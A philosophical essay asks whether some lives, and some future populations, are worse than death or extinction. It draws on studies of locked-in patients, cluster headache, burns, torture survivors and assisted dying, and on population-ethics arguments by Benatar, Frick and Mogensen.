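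People's satisfaction with their lives and their wish to keep living can both be misleading evidence of whether their lives are good for them. A lonely man who has learned to expect nothing may be satisfied with a life of drudgery and not mind if he died tonight, but most of us would doubt that his life is good for him. Another man is in constant pain and hates his life, but he wants to keep living because he is terrified of hell. A devout woman may think her life falls far short of what God asks of her and look forward to heaven, though she spends her days with friends and does useful work that she enjoys. Her life seems to be a good one, but a survey that asked about her satisfaction or her wish to live would not show this.

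People who agree on all the survey results can therefore still disagree about whether a life is good for the person living it.

### When contentment is suspect

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form when they unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. He distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what is possible. Elster objected to how the fox's preference came about, and his objection would hold even if the grapes really were sour.

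The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who adjust to severe deprivation. He cited a survey near Calcutta from the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which nearly half of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were a particularly deprived group, so their answers probably reflected low expectations. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to have no sense that anything was wrong until a government programme encouraged them to think otherwise.

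One could say something similar about the happy majority of locked-in patients. They had few options, and many must have lowered their expectations. Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who defends a positive view of physical disability, objects in *The Minority Body* (2016) that if adjusting to our options were enough to discredit a preference, very few of our preferences would survive. Some people who once wanted to be astronauts are now content with office work, and we don't conclude that their contentment is an illusion. To avoid this problem, Sen and Nussbaum also require that people have adjusted to something bad. But then we need an independent reason to think that disability is bad before we can dismiss what disabled people say about it, and whether it is bad is the question we started with.

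Common sense is not a good enough reason to dismiss a self-report. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's reminder that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. Barnes holds that disability is likewise a "mere difference", which doesn't by itself make someone worse off overall. Her view allows that a disability can involve particular losses, and in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* she accepts that it can be a harm in a restricted sense.

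Some of the harm comes from other people. *Surviving rectal cancer at the cost of a colostomy*, a survey in ten countries, found that patients in northern Europe generally felt less embarrassed and less restricted than patients elsewhere. In Israel, 79 per cent of patients felt at least some embarrassment about their colostomy, as did 67 per cent in Egypt.

The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu think the mere-difference view has unacceptable implications. They argue that if disability is no worse than its absence, it is hard to see why causing a disability would be wrong. Barnes answers that causing a disability usually involves acting without consent, imposing a difficult transition and interfering in someone's life. They respond that removing a disability involves the same things, yet few people think that curing a baby's blindness is as bad as causing it. In *Reply to Guy Kahane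 and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says they have badly misconstrued her view.

One can reject the mere-difference view and still accept Barnes's point about evidence. Her objection works well against someone who doubts locked-in patients' reports only because he finds their condition horrifying. It is weaker against Nussbaum, who had evidence of malnutrition that did not depend on anyone's intuitions.

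Serene Khader takes a middle position in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is suspicious of a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably disappear in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders should talk to the person instead of overruling them. A woman who lets her husband eat first, for example, may know that she is hungry and have decided that keeping the peace is worth it.

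Khader's test doesn't settle the case of the locked-in patients. Most would presumably take a cure if there were one, but that doesn't mean they would decide, once cured, that their locked-in years were not worth living.

A contented person may also be right about her own life but wrong about what others owe her. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's wellbeing from those that are unreliable guides to just policy. A wheelchair user may truthfully say that her life goes well although she can't get into the town hall, and the town should still build a ramp. Similarly, we can object to a tyranny without showing that its subjects are miserable. But to show that their lives are worse than death, we have to address their wellbeing.

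### Experiences that change the judge

Some experiences change people so much that we can't be sure whether to trust their judgment from before or after. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that your friends have become vampires and tell you it is wonderful. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you become one, and by then you may care about different things. So you can't tell whether your friends have discovered something good or just acquired a vampire's tastes.

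Paul distinguishes experiences that teach us something we couldn't have imagined, like tasting a durian for the first time, from those that also change our values and our sense of who we are, like becoming a parent. Becoming locked in is plausibly of the second kind. Unlike a healthy person, the patient knows what the condition is like, which is a good reason to trust the patient about daily life. But if they disagree about whether mobility matters more than company, experience alone doesn't make the patient right, and the healthy person's view has no extra authority because he held it first.

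Paul makes an exception for disasters such as being eaten by sharks. She writes that we needn't imagine these in detail because "we know every outcome is bad, whatever it is like". Someone who thinks a future is obviously worse than extinction could say the same about it. But it is hard to decide which cases are bad whatever they are like, since many people would have included locked-in syndrome.

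Reynolds (2021) argues in *Against Intuitive Horribleness* that people confuse a horrible event with the life that follows it. Having a leg amputated without anaesthetic is horrible, but this tells us little about life as a wheelchair user. He thinks we should be suspicious from the start when someone rejects disabled people's testimony because their lives seem intuitively horrible. That seems right for amputation, but his distinction depends on the horrible event ending, and some feared futures are terrible because the event would never end.

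### A contented patient and a contented slave

A locked-in patient might enjoy his family's visits and say his life is good. A slave who has enough to eat, is fond of the people around him and no longer thinks about freedom might also say he is content. We have little reason to believe slaveholders' claims that such slaves were common, but the case is a useful test of theories of wellbeing.

According to hedonism, wellbeing consists of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience, including emotions such as pride and grief. On this view, if both men have more pleasant than unpleasant experience, both lives are worth continuing. The owner wrongs the slave, but the slave's contentment still counts in full, even if someone altered his brain to produce it.

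In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel gives a reason to doubt that the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feelings settles whether a life is worth living. Suppose God tells you that the rest of your life will be slightly more unpleasant than pleasant, with some joy and no torture, and offers to remove your consciousness now. Kriegel would decline, and thinks declining would be rational. If he is right, being conscious has some value of its own, and the neutral point lies a little below the point where pleasant and unpleasant feelings balance. A hedonist could reply that we decline only because losing consciousness forever feels like dying, which we fear even when we shouldn't.

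According to desire theories, wellbeing is getting what you want. The patient wants to speak and can't, but he also wants to see his children grow up, and he does. The slave has stopped wanting freedom, so on the simplest version of the theory he loses nothing by not having it. *Well-Being*, a chapter by David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, illustrates a similar problem with the example of a political prisoner who gradually loses hope of release and stops wanting it, even though freedom would still seem to be good for her.

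Some desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they were well informed and deprivation hadn't distorted their desires. On this version, the slave is worse off than he thinks, because he would want to be free. But he might still prefer remaining a slave to dying, and if he wanted above all to stay with his children, his life could still be worth continuing.

According to objective-list theories, some things are good for us whether or not we want them. A typical list includes autonomy, close relationships, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment and health. The patient has lost his health and many chances to accomplish things, but he may still have close relationships and a good understanding of the world. The slave has very little autonomy, and his owner can end his relationships by selling him. So on these theories, the slave's life may be much worse than it feels to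 him.

It doesn't follow that the contented slave's life is worse than death. If lacking a good thing merely adds nothing, a life with few good things is poor but still above the neutral point. To fall below it, a life must also contain things that are bad in themselves. DeGrazia and Millum say that any plausible list of these will include suffering, but that theorists may disagree about whether illness and failure are bad in themselves or only the absence of something good. Someone could put the slave's life below the neutral point if they think being dominated is bad in itself, but not if they object only to his lack of freedom.

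Arguments about adaptive preferences can show that people are worse off than they report. Showing that those people would be better off dead takes a further argument, which is usually left out. Sen and Nussbaum wanted poor women to have better healthcare and clean water, and were not trying to show that these women would be better off dead.

### Control over one's situation

Shepherd (2018), in *Disabilities and wellbeing*, tries to explain why some disabilities make people worse off while others don't. He accepts that blindness, deafness and the loss of a limb can be neutral, because people can get the things that make life good in many ways. He borrows a comparison from the philosophers Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman, who point out that literacy makes many new experiences possible, but the best lives of our illiterate ancestors were probably as good as the best lives today.

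According to Shepherd, the harmful disabilities are mostly those that greatly reduce people's control over their situation, meaning their ability to seek out good experiences and avoid bad ones, direct their own thoughts and carry out plans. Equipment and carers can increase this control. He thinks locked-in syndrome tends to make people worse off because it greatly reduces their control. He thinks the minimally conscious state, in which severe brain damage leaves only limited awareness, is worse still because it also takes away control over one's thoughts.

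The French survey gives him some support. Bruno's happier patients were more likely to have recovered some speech, be able to take part in recreation as they wished, and feel that they could deal with events. The influence could run the other way, though, since happy people may be more inclined to say they can cope.

Shepherd allows that control doesn't explain everything, since chronic pain can make someone worse off even if they keep control. Wasserman suggested the opposite case to him, an imaginary psychosis in which friendly voices encourage the patient all day. Shepherd replies that a real condition like that would probably cause trouble, and that only a crude hedonist would think constant ecstasy made up for losing every other kind of experience.

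Shepherd's argument is about disability, but it also suggests a difference between the patient and the slave. A good carer helps a paralysed man do what he wants, while an overseer makes a healthy man do what someone else wants. But when Shepherd calls a disability bad, he means that people are worse off with it than without it. He accepts that locked-in patients with good care can have high wellbeing, so losing much of one's control doesn't by itself put a life below the neutral point.

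### Patients who are aware but cannot show it

Patients who seem vegetative but are aware have even less control than most locked-in patients. Kahane and Savulescu argued in 2009 that being conscious isn't enough to make such a life worth living, and that it may be better to let these patients die. Graham disagrees, arguing that with good care, including pain relief and things to listen to, a patient might have more pleasant experiences than unpleasant ones. On a hedonist view, that could be enough to make the life worth living, even if the patient's inner life were as simple as a contented baby's.

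Kahane and Savulescu doubted that isolated pleasures matter much to someone without lasting memories or plans, because little connects the person who enjoys one pleasure with the person who enjoys the next. Graham replies that at least some patients are not like this. The man who reported through a brain scanner that he was not in pain could also name his support worker, whom he had met only after his injury, so he must have formed new memories. He also indicated that he enjoyed watching hockey on television.

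Graham also objects to judging these patients by what makes life good for healthy adults. We don't think a small child's life is bad because she has no career, and a severe injury may similarly change what someone needs.

This is a good reply to anyone who is sure these patients would be better off dead, but it doesn't show that their lives are good. Much of the evidence comes from one man, who answered yes or no to questions other people thought to ask. He couldn't ask anyone to turn the hockey on or off when he was outside the scanner.

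## Extreme pain and torture

A paralysed man watching hockey can forget for a while that he can't move, but severe pain is much harder to forget. In *Pain Demands Attention* (1999), Christopher Eccleston and Geert Crombez argued that pain evolved to interrupt whatever we are doing so that we deal with a threat to our bodies. The interruption helps someone who has touched a hot stove, but it continues even when nobody can remove the cause of the pain.

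People who lose a function lose some good things, but they can often find others. Severe pain is bad in itself, and it also spoils the good things that remain. A man in agony still has his children, but he can hardly enjoy their visit. Pain also leaves him little else to think about, and people need to be able to turn their attention to other things in order to adapt.

People with milder pain can still have good lives. About half of the locked-in patients in one French survey were in pain, and most of those in Bruno's survey were happy.

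### During and between cluster headaches

Cluster headache causes attacks of severe pain around one eye. Without treatment, attacks last from 15 minutes to three hours and can occur up to eight times a day. Most patients have them in bouts separated by pain-free months. A treatment guideline, *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, notes that people have described the pain as worse than childbirth, kidney stones or gunshot wounds.

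Cluster headache attacks stop and start, so the same person can judge the condition both during the pain and when free of it. *Cluster headache suicidality* (Van Obberghen, Fabre and Lanteri-Minet, 2025) reviews research on suicidal thoughts among these patients, including a Korean study in which Ji Lee and colleagues questioned 175 people about each phase of the illness.

| | During attacks | Between attacks | Between bouts |
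|---|---|---|---|
| Had thought it would be better to die | 64.2% | 4% | 0% |
| Had thought of killing themselves | 35.8% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

Only 54 people answered for the periods between bouts, but the drop is too large to be due to sampling error. During an attack, most of these patients thought they would be better off dead, but within hours almost none still thought so.

It is less clear how common such thoughts are among all patients. Van Obberghen and colleagues report them in 44.6 per cent of patients in studies that recruited through specialist clinics and patients' associations, and in 5.2 per cent of patients in two large sets of medical records. They compare the lower figure with the 9.2 per cent of people in 17 countries who have ever had suicidal thoughts, and conclude that the overall risk doesn't seem higher than in the general population.

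That comparison is hard to accept because the medical records covered a few years at most and included only suicidal thoughts that a patient mentioned and someone wrote down, while the 9.2 per cent comes from interviews about people's whole lives. The same review cites a Danish study of 6,872 people with cluster headache and related disorders, who died by suicide at 2.4 times the rate of matched controls. The specialist studies are biased in the opposite direction because they over-represent the worst cases.

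### Bad hours and bad lives

An attack can be worse than having no experience at all without making the patient's life bad on the whole. Suppose someone has two one-hour attacks a day during a bout that lasts eight weeks each year. That comes to 112 hours, or about 2 per cent of the time she is awake. If each of her other 5,728 waking hours is worth 1 and each hour of an attack is worth −*a*, the year is worth

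5,728 − 112*a*

and it falls below zero only if *a* is more than about 51. If she instead had four such attacks every day of the year, she would be in pain for four of her sixteen waking hours, and *a* would only have to be more than 3.

Simple addition may be the wrong way to combine these hours, and some people think no amount of happiness can make up for the worst of them. But the example shows why "worse than death" is a misleading description of a short episode. She would surely choose to be unconscious during an attack, but death would also take away the other ten months of the year.

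The Korean patients' answers between attacks are the better guide to whether their lives are worth continuing, and those during attacks to how bad an attack is. Between attacks, the patients had been through both the pain and the relief, usually many times. But people who are free of pain may not remember accurately what it was like, which makes this way of using the answers harder to defend.

### Burns and torture

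Serious burns are extremely painful, and so is much of the treatment. In 2007 Robert Edwards and colleagues reported on 128 people they had followed after hospital treatment for burns. At each assessment, roughly a quarter to a third had some suicidal thoughts, including passive ones about being better off dead. The only consistent predictor of these thoughts was how much pain people had been in when they left hospital.

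In *Long-term Outcome of Children Surviving Massive Burns* (2000), Robert Sheridan and colleagues traced people who had survived burns to at least 70 per cent of their bodies as children. An average of almost fifteen years later, their quality of life was similar to the general population's in most respects, although some had serious physical limitations. Neither study shows what patients thought during the worst weeks of treatment.

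The evidence about torture was also mostly collected afterwards. In 2009, Zachary Steel and colleagues combined surveys of more than 80,000 refugees and other people affected by conflict. They found that about 31 per cent had post-traumatic stress disorder, and that torture was the factor most strongly associated with it. For a 2007 study, Metin Başoğlu and colleagues interviewed 279 torture survivors from the former Yugoslavia. Humiliation, threats and other psychological methods had caused them about as much distress as physical torture, and those who had felt less control tended to have more lasting trauma. So the amount of physical pain is a poor measure of how bad torture is.

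These surveys didn't ask whether people would have preferred to die while it was happening. The essayist Jean Améry, whom the SS tortured in Belgium in 1943, came close to answering that question in *At the Mind's Limits* (1966). He wrote that torture reduces a person entirely to a body, and that someone who has been tortured stays tortured. He also admitted that he would probably have betrayed his comrades in the Resistance if he had known their real names.

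Améry had joined the Resistance knowing that he could be killed for it. If pain could have made him betray people he had risked death for, it may have been worse for him than death. But the pain may instead have overpowered his judgment, so that he would have done anything to stop it, whether or not stopping it was worth betraying them. We can't distinguish these explanations by what people do under torture, which is one reason to ask survivors for their considered opinion later. But that opinion is also imperfect evidence, because survivors are no longer in pain when they give it.

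### Judging pain without feeling it

George Loewenstein, one of the dialysis researchers, argues that people in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how strongly a "hot" state such as pain, hunger or fear would affect them. He calls this the hot–cold empathy gap. It affects our judgments of other people and of our own past and future selves.

In four experiments, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011), in *What Constitutes Torture?*, asked people whether particular interrogation tactics were torture. People who were feeling a mild version of the pain a tactic causes were more likely to say yes. In one experiment, some people judged the use of cold while they had an arm in iced water. Others had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier, and they judged it much like people who had never put it in. The fourth experiment suggested that at least part of the difference came from people who weren't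 in pain underestimating it, rather than from people in pain exaggerating.

An earlier experiment suggests that people can judge accurately how much something will hurt and still not know how much they would want it to stop. In *Enduring Pain for Money*, Read and Loewenstein (1999) offered people money to hold a hand in iced water. Some had already felt the cold, either moments or a week before, and others had only read a description. Both groups gave similar ratings of how intense the pain would be, but those who hadn't felt it agreed to endure more of it for the money.

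The same paper cites a study of pregnant women who had given birth before. Many said they didn't want an anaesthetic this time, then changed their minds during labour.

Health professionals, who see pain every day, also underrate it. They rated pain lower than patients did in 62 of 80 studies that compared the two, and higher in only one. The gap tended to grow as the pain got worse. But emergency staff were far more pessimistic about quadriplegia than the people who lived with it, so we can't correct outsiders' judgments by moving them all in the same direction. Healthy people may rate life with paralysis too low and life in extreme pain too high.

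These experiments used mild pain that lasted for minutes and that people could stop at any time. The gap probably would not close for pain far worse than anything the outsider had felt, but nobody can ethically test this.

### Remembering pain

People don't remember pain in proportion to how much they felt. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes the experiment that made this famous. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, people did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most but less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, a clear majority chose the longer one.

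Their choice fits the peak-end rule. Kahneman and Riis described this as a tendency to judge an episode by its worst moment and its end. Suppose the pain was at 8 out of 10 for the first minute and at 6 for the extra half-minute. Multiplying pain by seconds gives a total of 8 × 60 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 6 × 30 = 660 for the long one. But the average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long trial as less bad.

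Colonoscopy patients show the same pattern. In a trial that Armitage also describes, doctors briefly left the instrument still at the end of the procedure, which made the last moments less painful. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant and were more likely to come back for another.

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined the research on the peak-end rule and found that it has a large effect on how people remember an experience, larger than the effect of duration. Survivors may therefore remember an ordeal as less bad than it was if it eased off gradually or if they give little weight to its length. But the rule can also make memories too harsh, because one terrible minute in a fairly comfortable hour would count for far more than its share.

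The rule may also matter less for old memories. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a study of patients' memories of doctor visits, cites research in which the effect faded somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. After that, people relied more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. Smith and colleagues suspected that former colostomy patients did the same.

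People also don't simply forget how much something hurt. *Memory of pain in adults* (Adamczyk, Farley and colleagues, 2019) notes that some studies have found remembered pain to be accurate, while others have found it too high or too low. Read and Loewenstein found little evidence for the popular belief that women quickly forget labour pain, and in what may be the best-controlled study, women remembered it as worse than it had been. However, they point out that a patient who repeats last month's rating may be remembering the number rather than the pain.

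The empathy gap is therefore the stronger reason to think that people who are not in pain underestimate how bad it is. Memory may also be unreliable about how long pain lasted, which matters a good deal when judging whether a condition would be bearable for decades.

### Dax Cowart

In 1973 a gas explosion killed Dax Cowart's father and burned more than two thirds of Cowart's body. Cowart, who was 25, lost his sight and the use of his hands. For more than a year doctors treated his burns against his will, while he asked them to let him die. Two psychiatrists found him competent to make that decision. He later became a lawyer, and in 1996 he discussed his case in public with Robert Burt, a law professor. The transcript appeared as Cowart and Burt's *Confronting Death* (1998).

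Cowart told the audience that he was happier than most people. He also said that several times a year he asked himself whether, knowing what he now knew, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die in the same circumstances, and that he always answered yes.

He had wanted to die mainly because of the pain. His future quality of life was "a distant second", and he freely admitted that he had been wrong to think life would not be worth living if he was blind and disfigured. But he had also underestimated how bad pain could be. Before the accident he had assumed that doctors would never let a patient suffer like that, and the pain turned out to be far beyond anything he had known was possible.

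In the hospital, Cowart knew the pain better than anyone, but he didn't know what his later life would be like. Burt argued that someone in that position owes his carers time to treat the pain and show him what is possible. Cowart was willing to listen to arguments, but for him "one hour was an eternity", and he thought no one should have asked him for more than a day.

By 1996 he knew his life after treatment well, but he said that even he could not fully appreciate what a patient on a burns ward was going through, because the mind blocks out much of the pain. If the empathy gap affected him, it should have made the treatment seem more acceptable in retrospect, so his testimony is stronger because he still rejected it.

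There is some reason to doubt Cowart's account of his motives. Burt read out an interview from the time of the treatment, in which Cowart called blindness a big factor and said there was "no way that I want to go on as a blind and a cripple". Pain may have become more prominent in his memory after he learned that he could live well with his disabilities. Cowart also conceded that he might have agreed to treatment if his pain had been under control and he had received much better support.

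His answer also combines a claim about rights with one about value. Cowart insisted that freedom includes the freedom to choose wrongly. That claim alone is not evidence about whether the pain was worse than death, because a patient can have the right to refuse treatment that would be good for him. But *Rights, Truth and Consent* (Pecorino, 2002) also quotes him as saying that the price in pain was "much too high" and that pain can be so terrible "that death is a better option".

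Cowart could be glad to be alive and still think that surviving was not worth the pain, perhaps because we care much less about our own pain once it is past. Parfit described a patient who wakes up in hospital unable to remember whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most of us in his place would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Cowart's pain was likewise behind him when he enjoyed his life in 1996, but he gave it full weight when he imagined facing the same treatment again.

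When we judge whether a life was worth having as a whole, pain should presumably count the same whenever it happened. Cowart said it took him seven years after the explosion to reach a life that was really worth living, and he tried to kill himself during that time. By 1996 he had had about sixteen good years, and he still would not have gone through the treatment to have them. He acknowledged that other burns survivors might disagree. His case shows that someone can make this judgment while knowing both the suffering and the good years unusually well, and without assuming that disabled people must be miserable.

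### What a wish to die shows

Doctors often say that uncontrolled suffering is worse than death. Steyn and Bondo (2024), in *Perspectives and attitudes of South African medical professionals towards active euthanasia*, interviewed 13 doctors, including opponents of euthanasia, and almost all agreed. All 13 could think of patients they considered worse off than dead. They were judging other people's suffering, but outsiders are at least as likely to underestimate such suffering as to exaggerate it.

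People who ask for help to die more often give reasons other than pain. In Oregon, which has published figures since 1998, doctors have reported concern about losing autonomy for about nine in ten of the people who died under the state's assisted-dying law, and pain or worry about future pain for fewer than a third. In Canada's figures for 2022, more than half gave pain or worry about it as a reason, but even more gave the loss of meaningful activities.

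We can't use the number of assisted deaths to count people in unbearable pain, because many of these patients were worried about losing independence. Many also had good pain relief, so the fact that pain was not what troubled them most doesn't show that pain is easier to bear than dependence. Outsiders are known to overestimate how bad losing independence is, though patients close to death have less time to adapt than someone paralysed at thirty.

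A wish to die can also come from depression. Harvey Chochinov and colleagues interviewed 200 terminally ill patients for *Desire for Death in the Terminally Ill* (1995). Of the 8.5 per cent with a serious and persistent desire to die, 59 per cent were depressed, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Two weeks later, the researchers could re-interview only six of the patients who had wanted to die, and the desire had weakened in four of them.

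Treating depression doesn't always change what people want. When Linda Ganzini and colleagues treated depressed older patients in the early 1990s, most were no more willing to accept life-sustaining treatment after they improved. Those who had been most severely depressed and hopeless did become more willing.

The pain of cluster headache seems to contribute to suicidal thoughts independently of depression. *Risks of suicide in migraine, non-migraine headache, back, and neck pain*, a review of research on pain and suicide, describes two studies which found that cluster headache at least doubled the odds of suicidal thoughts, even after researchers accounted for depression and demoralisation, a state of hopelessness and feeling unable to cope. In *Demoralization predicts suicidality in patients with cluster headache*, Koo, Bayoumi and colleagues (2021) compared patients with similar people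 who didn't have the condition. Among the patients, they found that demoralisation predicted suicidal thoughts and depression did not, but the sample was small and the results are also compatible with a large effect of depression.

Even when depression explains a wish to die, the person may be right about how bad life is at the moment, because depression is itself a form of suffering. Depressed people tend to misjudge the future, because they can't believe that they will feel better. If a wish to die passes with treatment, or when a headache stops, that is good evidence that the person had something to live for. But it doesn't show that the suffering was mild, and it offers no reassurance about someone whose pain will never stop.

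## From a life worse than death to a future worse than extinction

Even if we knew exactly how well life would go for everyone in some future, we would not know whether extinction would be better. That also depends on whether it is good to create new lives and on how to weigh one person's misery against another's happiness.

### Worth continuing and worth starting

The philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm, even for people whose lives go well. If someone exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of her pain is good although nobody enjoys it, while the absence of her pleasure isn't bad because nobody misses it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

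Most philosophers reject Benatar's argument. If the absence of pain can be good when there is nobody to enjoy it, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure can't be bad when there is nobody to miss it. The argument also implies that it would have been better not to start a blissful life that contained a single pinprick.

But Benatar thinks a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing, because death annihilates the person and may also deprive them of good things. He therefore doesn't conclude that we should all kill ourselves. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines whether these two claims about death prevent his view from implying that we would be better off dead.

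One can think Benatar is wrong about ordinary lives and still accept his distinction. A locked-in man may want to live to see his daughter's wedding, but that is no reason to create a person who would spend a whole life locked in. A woman who had seventy good years and then a month of agony had a life worth starting, although the last month may not have been worth living through.

Nearly all the evidence from residents is about whether a life is worth continuing. But in a long future, almost everyone has yet to be born, so extinction would mainly prevent lives from starting. If a life has to be better to be worth starting than to be worth continuing, a future could be worse than an empty one even if everyone in it were right to want to go on living. Some philosophers deny that the two thresholds differ, and the survey in Brazil, China and the UK gives them weak support.

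### What extinction ends

Humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed, if everyone stopped having children. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because of the happiness it would prevent. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because it harms the people who die in it would see nothing wrong with a voluntary and painless end.

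Extinction would also be a loss to the last people alive. Handfield, in *A good exit*, a paper on how our species should end, takes up James Lenman's comparison between imminent extinction and discovering that you can't have the children you planned to have. Much of what people work for, such as a science or a political movement, depends on others carrying it on. Samuel Scheffler goes further and argues that many ordinary activities would lose much of their value for us if we knew nobody would come after us.

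Handfield thinks this is the most powerful reason to prolong the species, but he points out that some generation has to be the last, because the universe won't stay habitable forever. Delaying extinction passes the loss on to later people. Each generation has this reason not to be the last, however miserable its descendants would be. On Handfield's view, people near the end may face a tragic choice between their own attachments and an impartial duty to let the species end.

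This loss is a reason to prefer survival only if the survivors would continue something we care about. A regime that burned the libraries and banned every existing religion would end most of our projects as surely as extinction would.

### The view that no fate is worse than death

Some people hold that no fate is worse than death, and that a single death is worse than any amount of suffering by any number of people. They also worry that if we say otherwise, somebody powerful might decide to destroy humanity to spare it from a terrible future. That is a good reason to be careful when discussing the idea that some fates are worse than death, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false.

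Few people live as though death were worse than any amount of pain. Patients accept a small risk of dying under a general anaesthetic for operations that only relieve pain, which would be a mistake if that view were true. Dax Cowart still thought after years of happiness that he should have been allowed to die, which is direct testimony against it. A minority do seem to believe something similar about their own lives, including the people in Devlin's interviews who couldn't think of any health problem worse than death.

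Even if no fate is worse than death, some futures could be worse than extinction. Everyone who is born will presumably die, so a future with another hundred billion people contains another hundred billion deaths. If deaths are what we most want to avoid, an empty future looks better. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to add that death is bad only because of what it takes away, or that creating a life is good enough to make up for its ending. Those are claims about starting lives, and they don't follow from the view that no fate is worse than death.

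### One population under six views

Imagine a future with 10 billion people. Life as a whole is worth +2 for 90 per cent of them and −10 for the other 10 per cent, where 0 is the neutral point. Extinction is again worth 0.

| View | Total, in billions | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything up | 18 − 10 = +8 | Better |
| Suffering counts four times | 18 − 40 = −22 | Worse |
| Nothing can outweigh extreme suffering | No total needed | Worse |
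| Creating happy people is neutral | 0 − 10 = −10 | Worse |
| A life is worth starting only above +1 | (9 × 1) − (1 × 11) = −2 | Worse |
| Outcomes with different people can't be ranked | None | Neither |

These views all start from the same facts about how well each person's life goes. With the formula *V* = *H* − *kS*, the future is better than extinction if *k* is below 1.8 and worse if *k* is above 1.8. On the view that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, and if a life at −10 counts as extreme, the future is worse than extinction even if only one of the 10 billion people lives at −10 and all the others are happy.

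A more familiar idea is to judge a future by its average, which here is +0.8. But an empty world has no average, so comparing any future with extinction this way requires an extra rule.

One reason to give suffering extra weight is that some people get the good and others get the bad. When someone has a painful operation and then enjoys thirty healthy years, the same person suffers and benefits. But nothing that happens to the nine billion people at +2 compensates the one billion at −10. You can therefore consistently accept a trade within your own life and reject the same trade between strangers.

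### The procreation asymmetry

The idea in the table that creating happy people is neutral draws on beliefs that most of us hold. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Earl, 2017) starts from two of them. It would be wrong to create a child whose short life would contain little but intense pain, if nothing else important was at stake, but it is not wrong to decline to create a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry. They usually say that a future person's misery is a reason not to create her, but her happiness is not, by itself, a reason to create her.

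Applied to the whole future, this belief seems to favour extinction. Some future people will almost certainly have miserable lives, which counts against continuing, while the happy lives don't count in favour of it. In *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, Pettersson (2013) argues that it is hard to interpret neutrality about creating people without creating reasons to prefer an empty future, at least for social policy.

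Defenders of the asymmetry, including Johann Frick, reply that the good things in a life can justify creating it despite the bad things, even though they are not reasons to create it. A happy child's pleasures offset the toothaches and heartbreaks in the same life, so parents do nothing wrong by having her. This is a good answer to the charge that the asymmetry forbids having children, but it is less clear that it helps with the population in the table, where the pleasures and the misery belong to different people.

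### Mogensen's argument

People who dislike the asymmetry may still end up with a view that makes extinction look attractive. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives one from five premises that each look reasonable:

1. Of any two populations, one is better than the other or they are equally good.
2. If population A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
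3. Adding the same unaffected people to two populations doesn't change which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. However many good lives we add to a world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only just below neutral.

The conclusion is that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives come with it.

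The first half of the proof shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of lives just below neutral. Suppose the number in premise 4 is ten billion, and suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand lives just below neutral. We could then replace the ten billion tortured lives one at a time and conclude that they were no worse than ten trillion lives just below neutral. That contradicts premise 4, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of a thousand.

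For the second half, start with a world *X* and add any number of wonderful lives, *Y*. By premise 5, there is some number *n* of lives just below neutral that would make the addition bad overall. Write ≻ for "is better than". Then

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n* lives just below neutral ≻ *X* + *Y* + one tortured life

The last step holds because a single tortured life is worse than all *n* of the others.

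Each premise has its critics. Some philosophers reject the first, that we can always rank two populations. They hold that very different populations may be neither better nor worse than each other, nor exactly equal. Mogensen finds this plausible, but the other four premises still imply that some number of tortured lives is too many for any amount of happiness to outweigh. One estimate puts the number of future people at 10²⁸. If ten billion tortured lives are too many, only one in a billion billion of those people would have to live such a life for the future to contain that many.

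Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have questioned whether "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If we replace a year of torture with slightly milder pain that lasts much longer, then with pain that is milder and longer still, each change may seem to make things worse. Yet after enough changes we reach a mild ache lasting for ages, which seems better than the torture. Mogensen can't take abandoning transitivity seriously, and it seems more likely that we misjudge one of the steps.

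The third premise conflicts with any view on which the value of a new life depends on how many others there are or how well they are doing. On one such view, the first million happy people matter more than the ten-thousandth million. Views of this kind can imply that whether we should have children depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Derek Parfit thought absurd.

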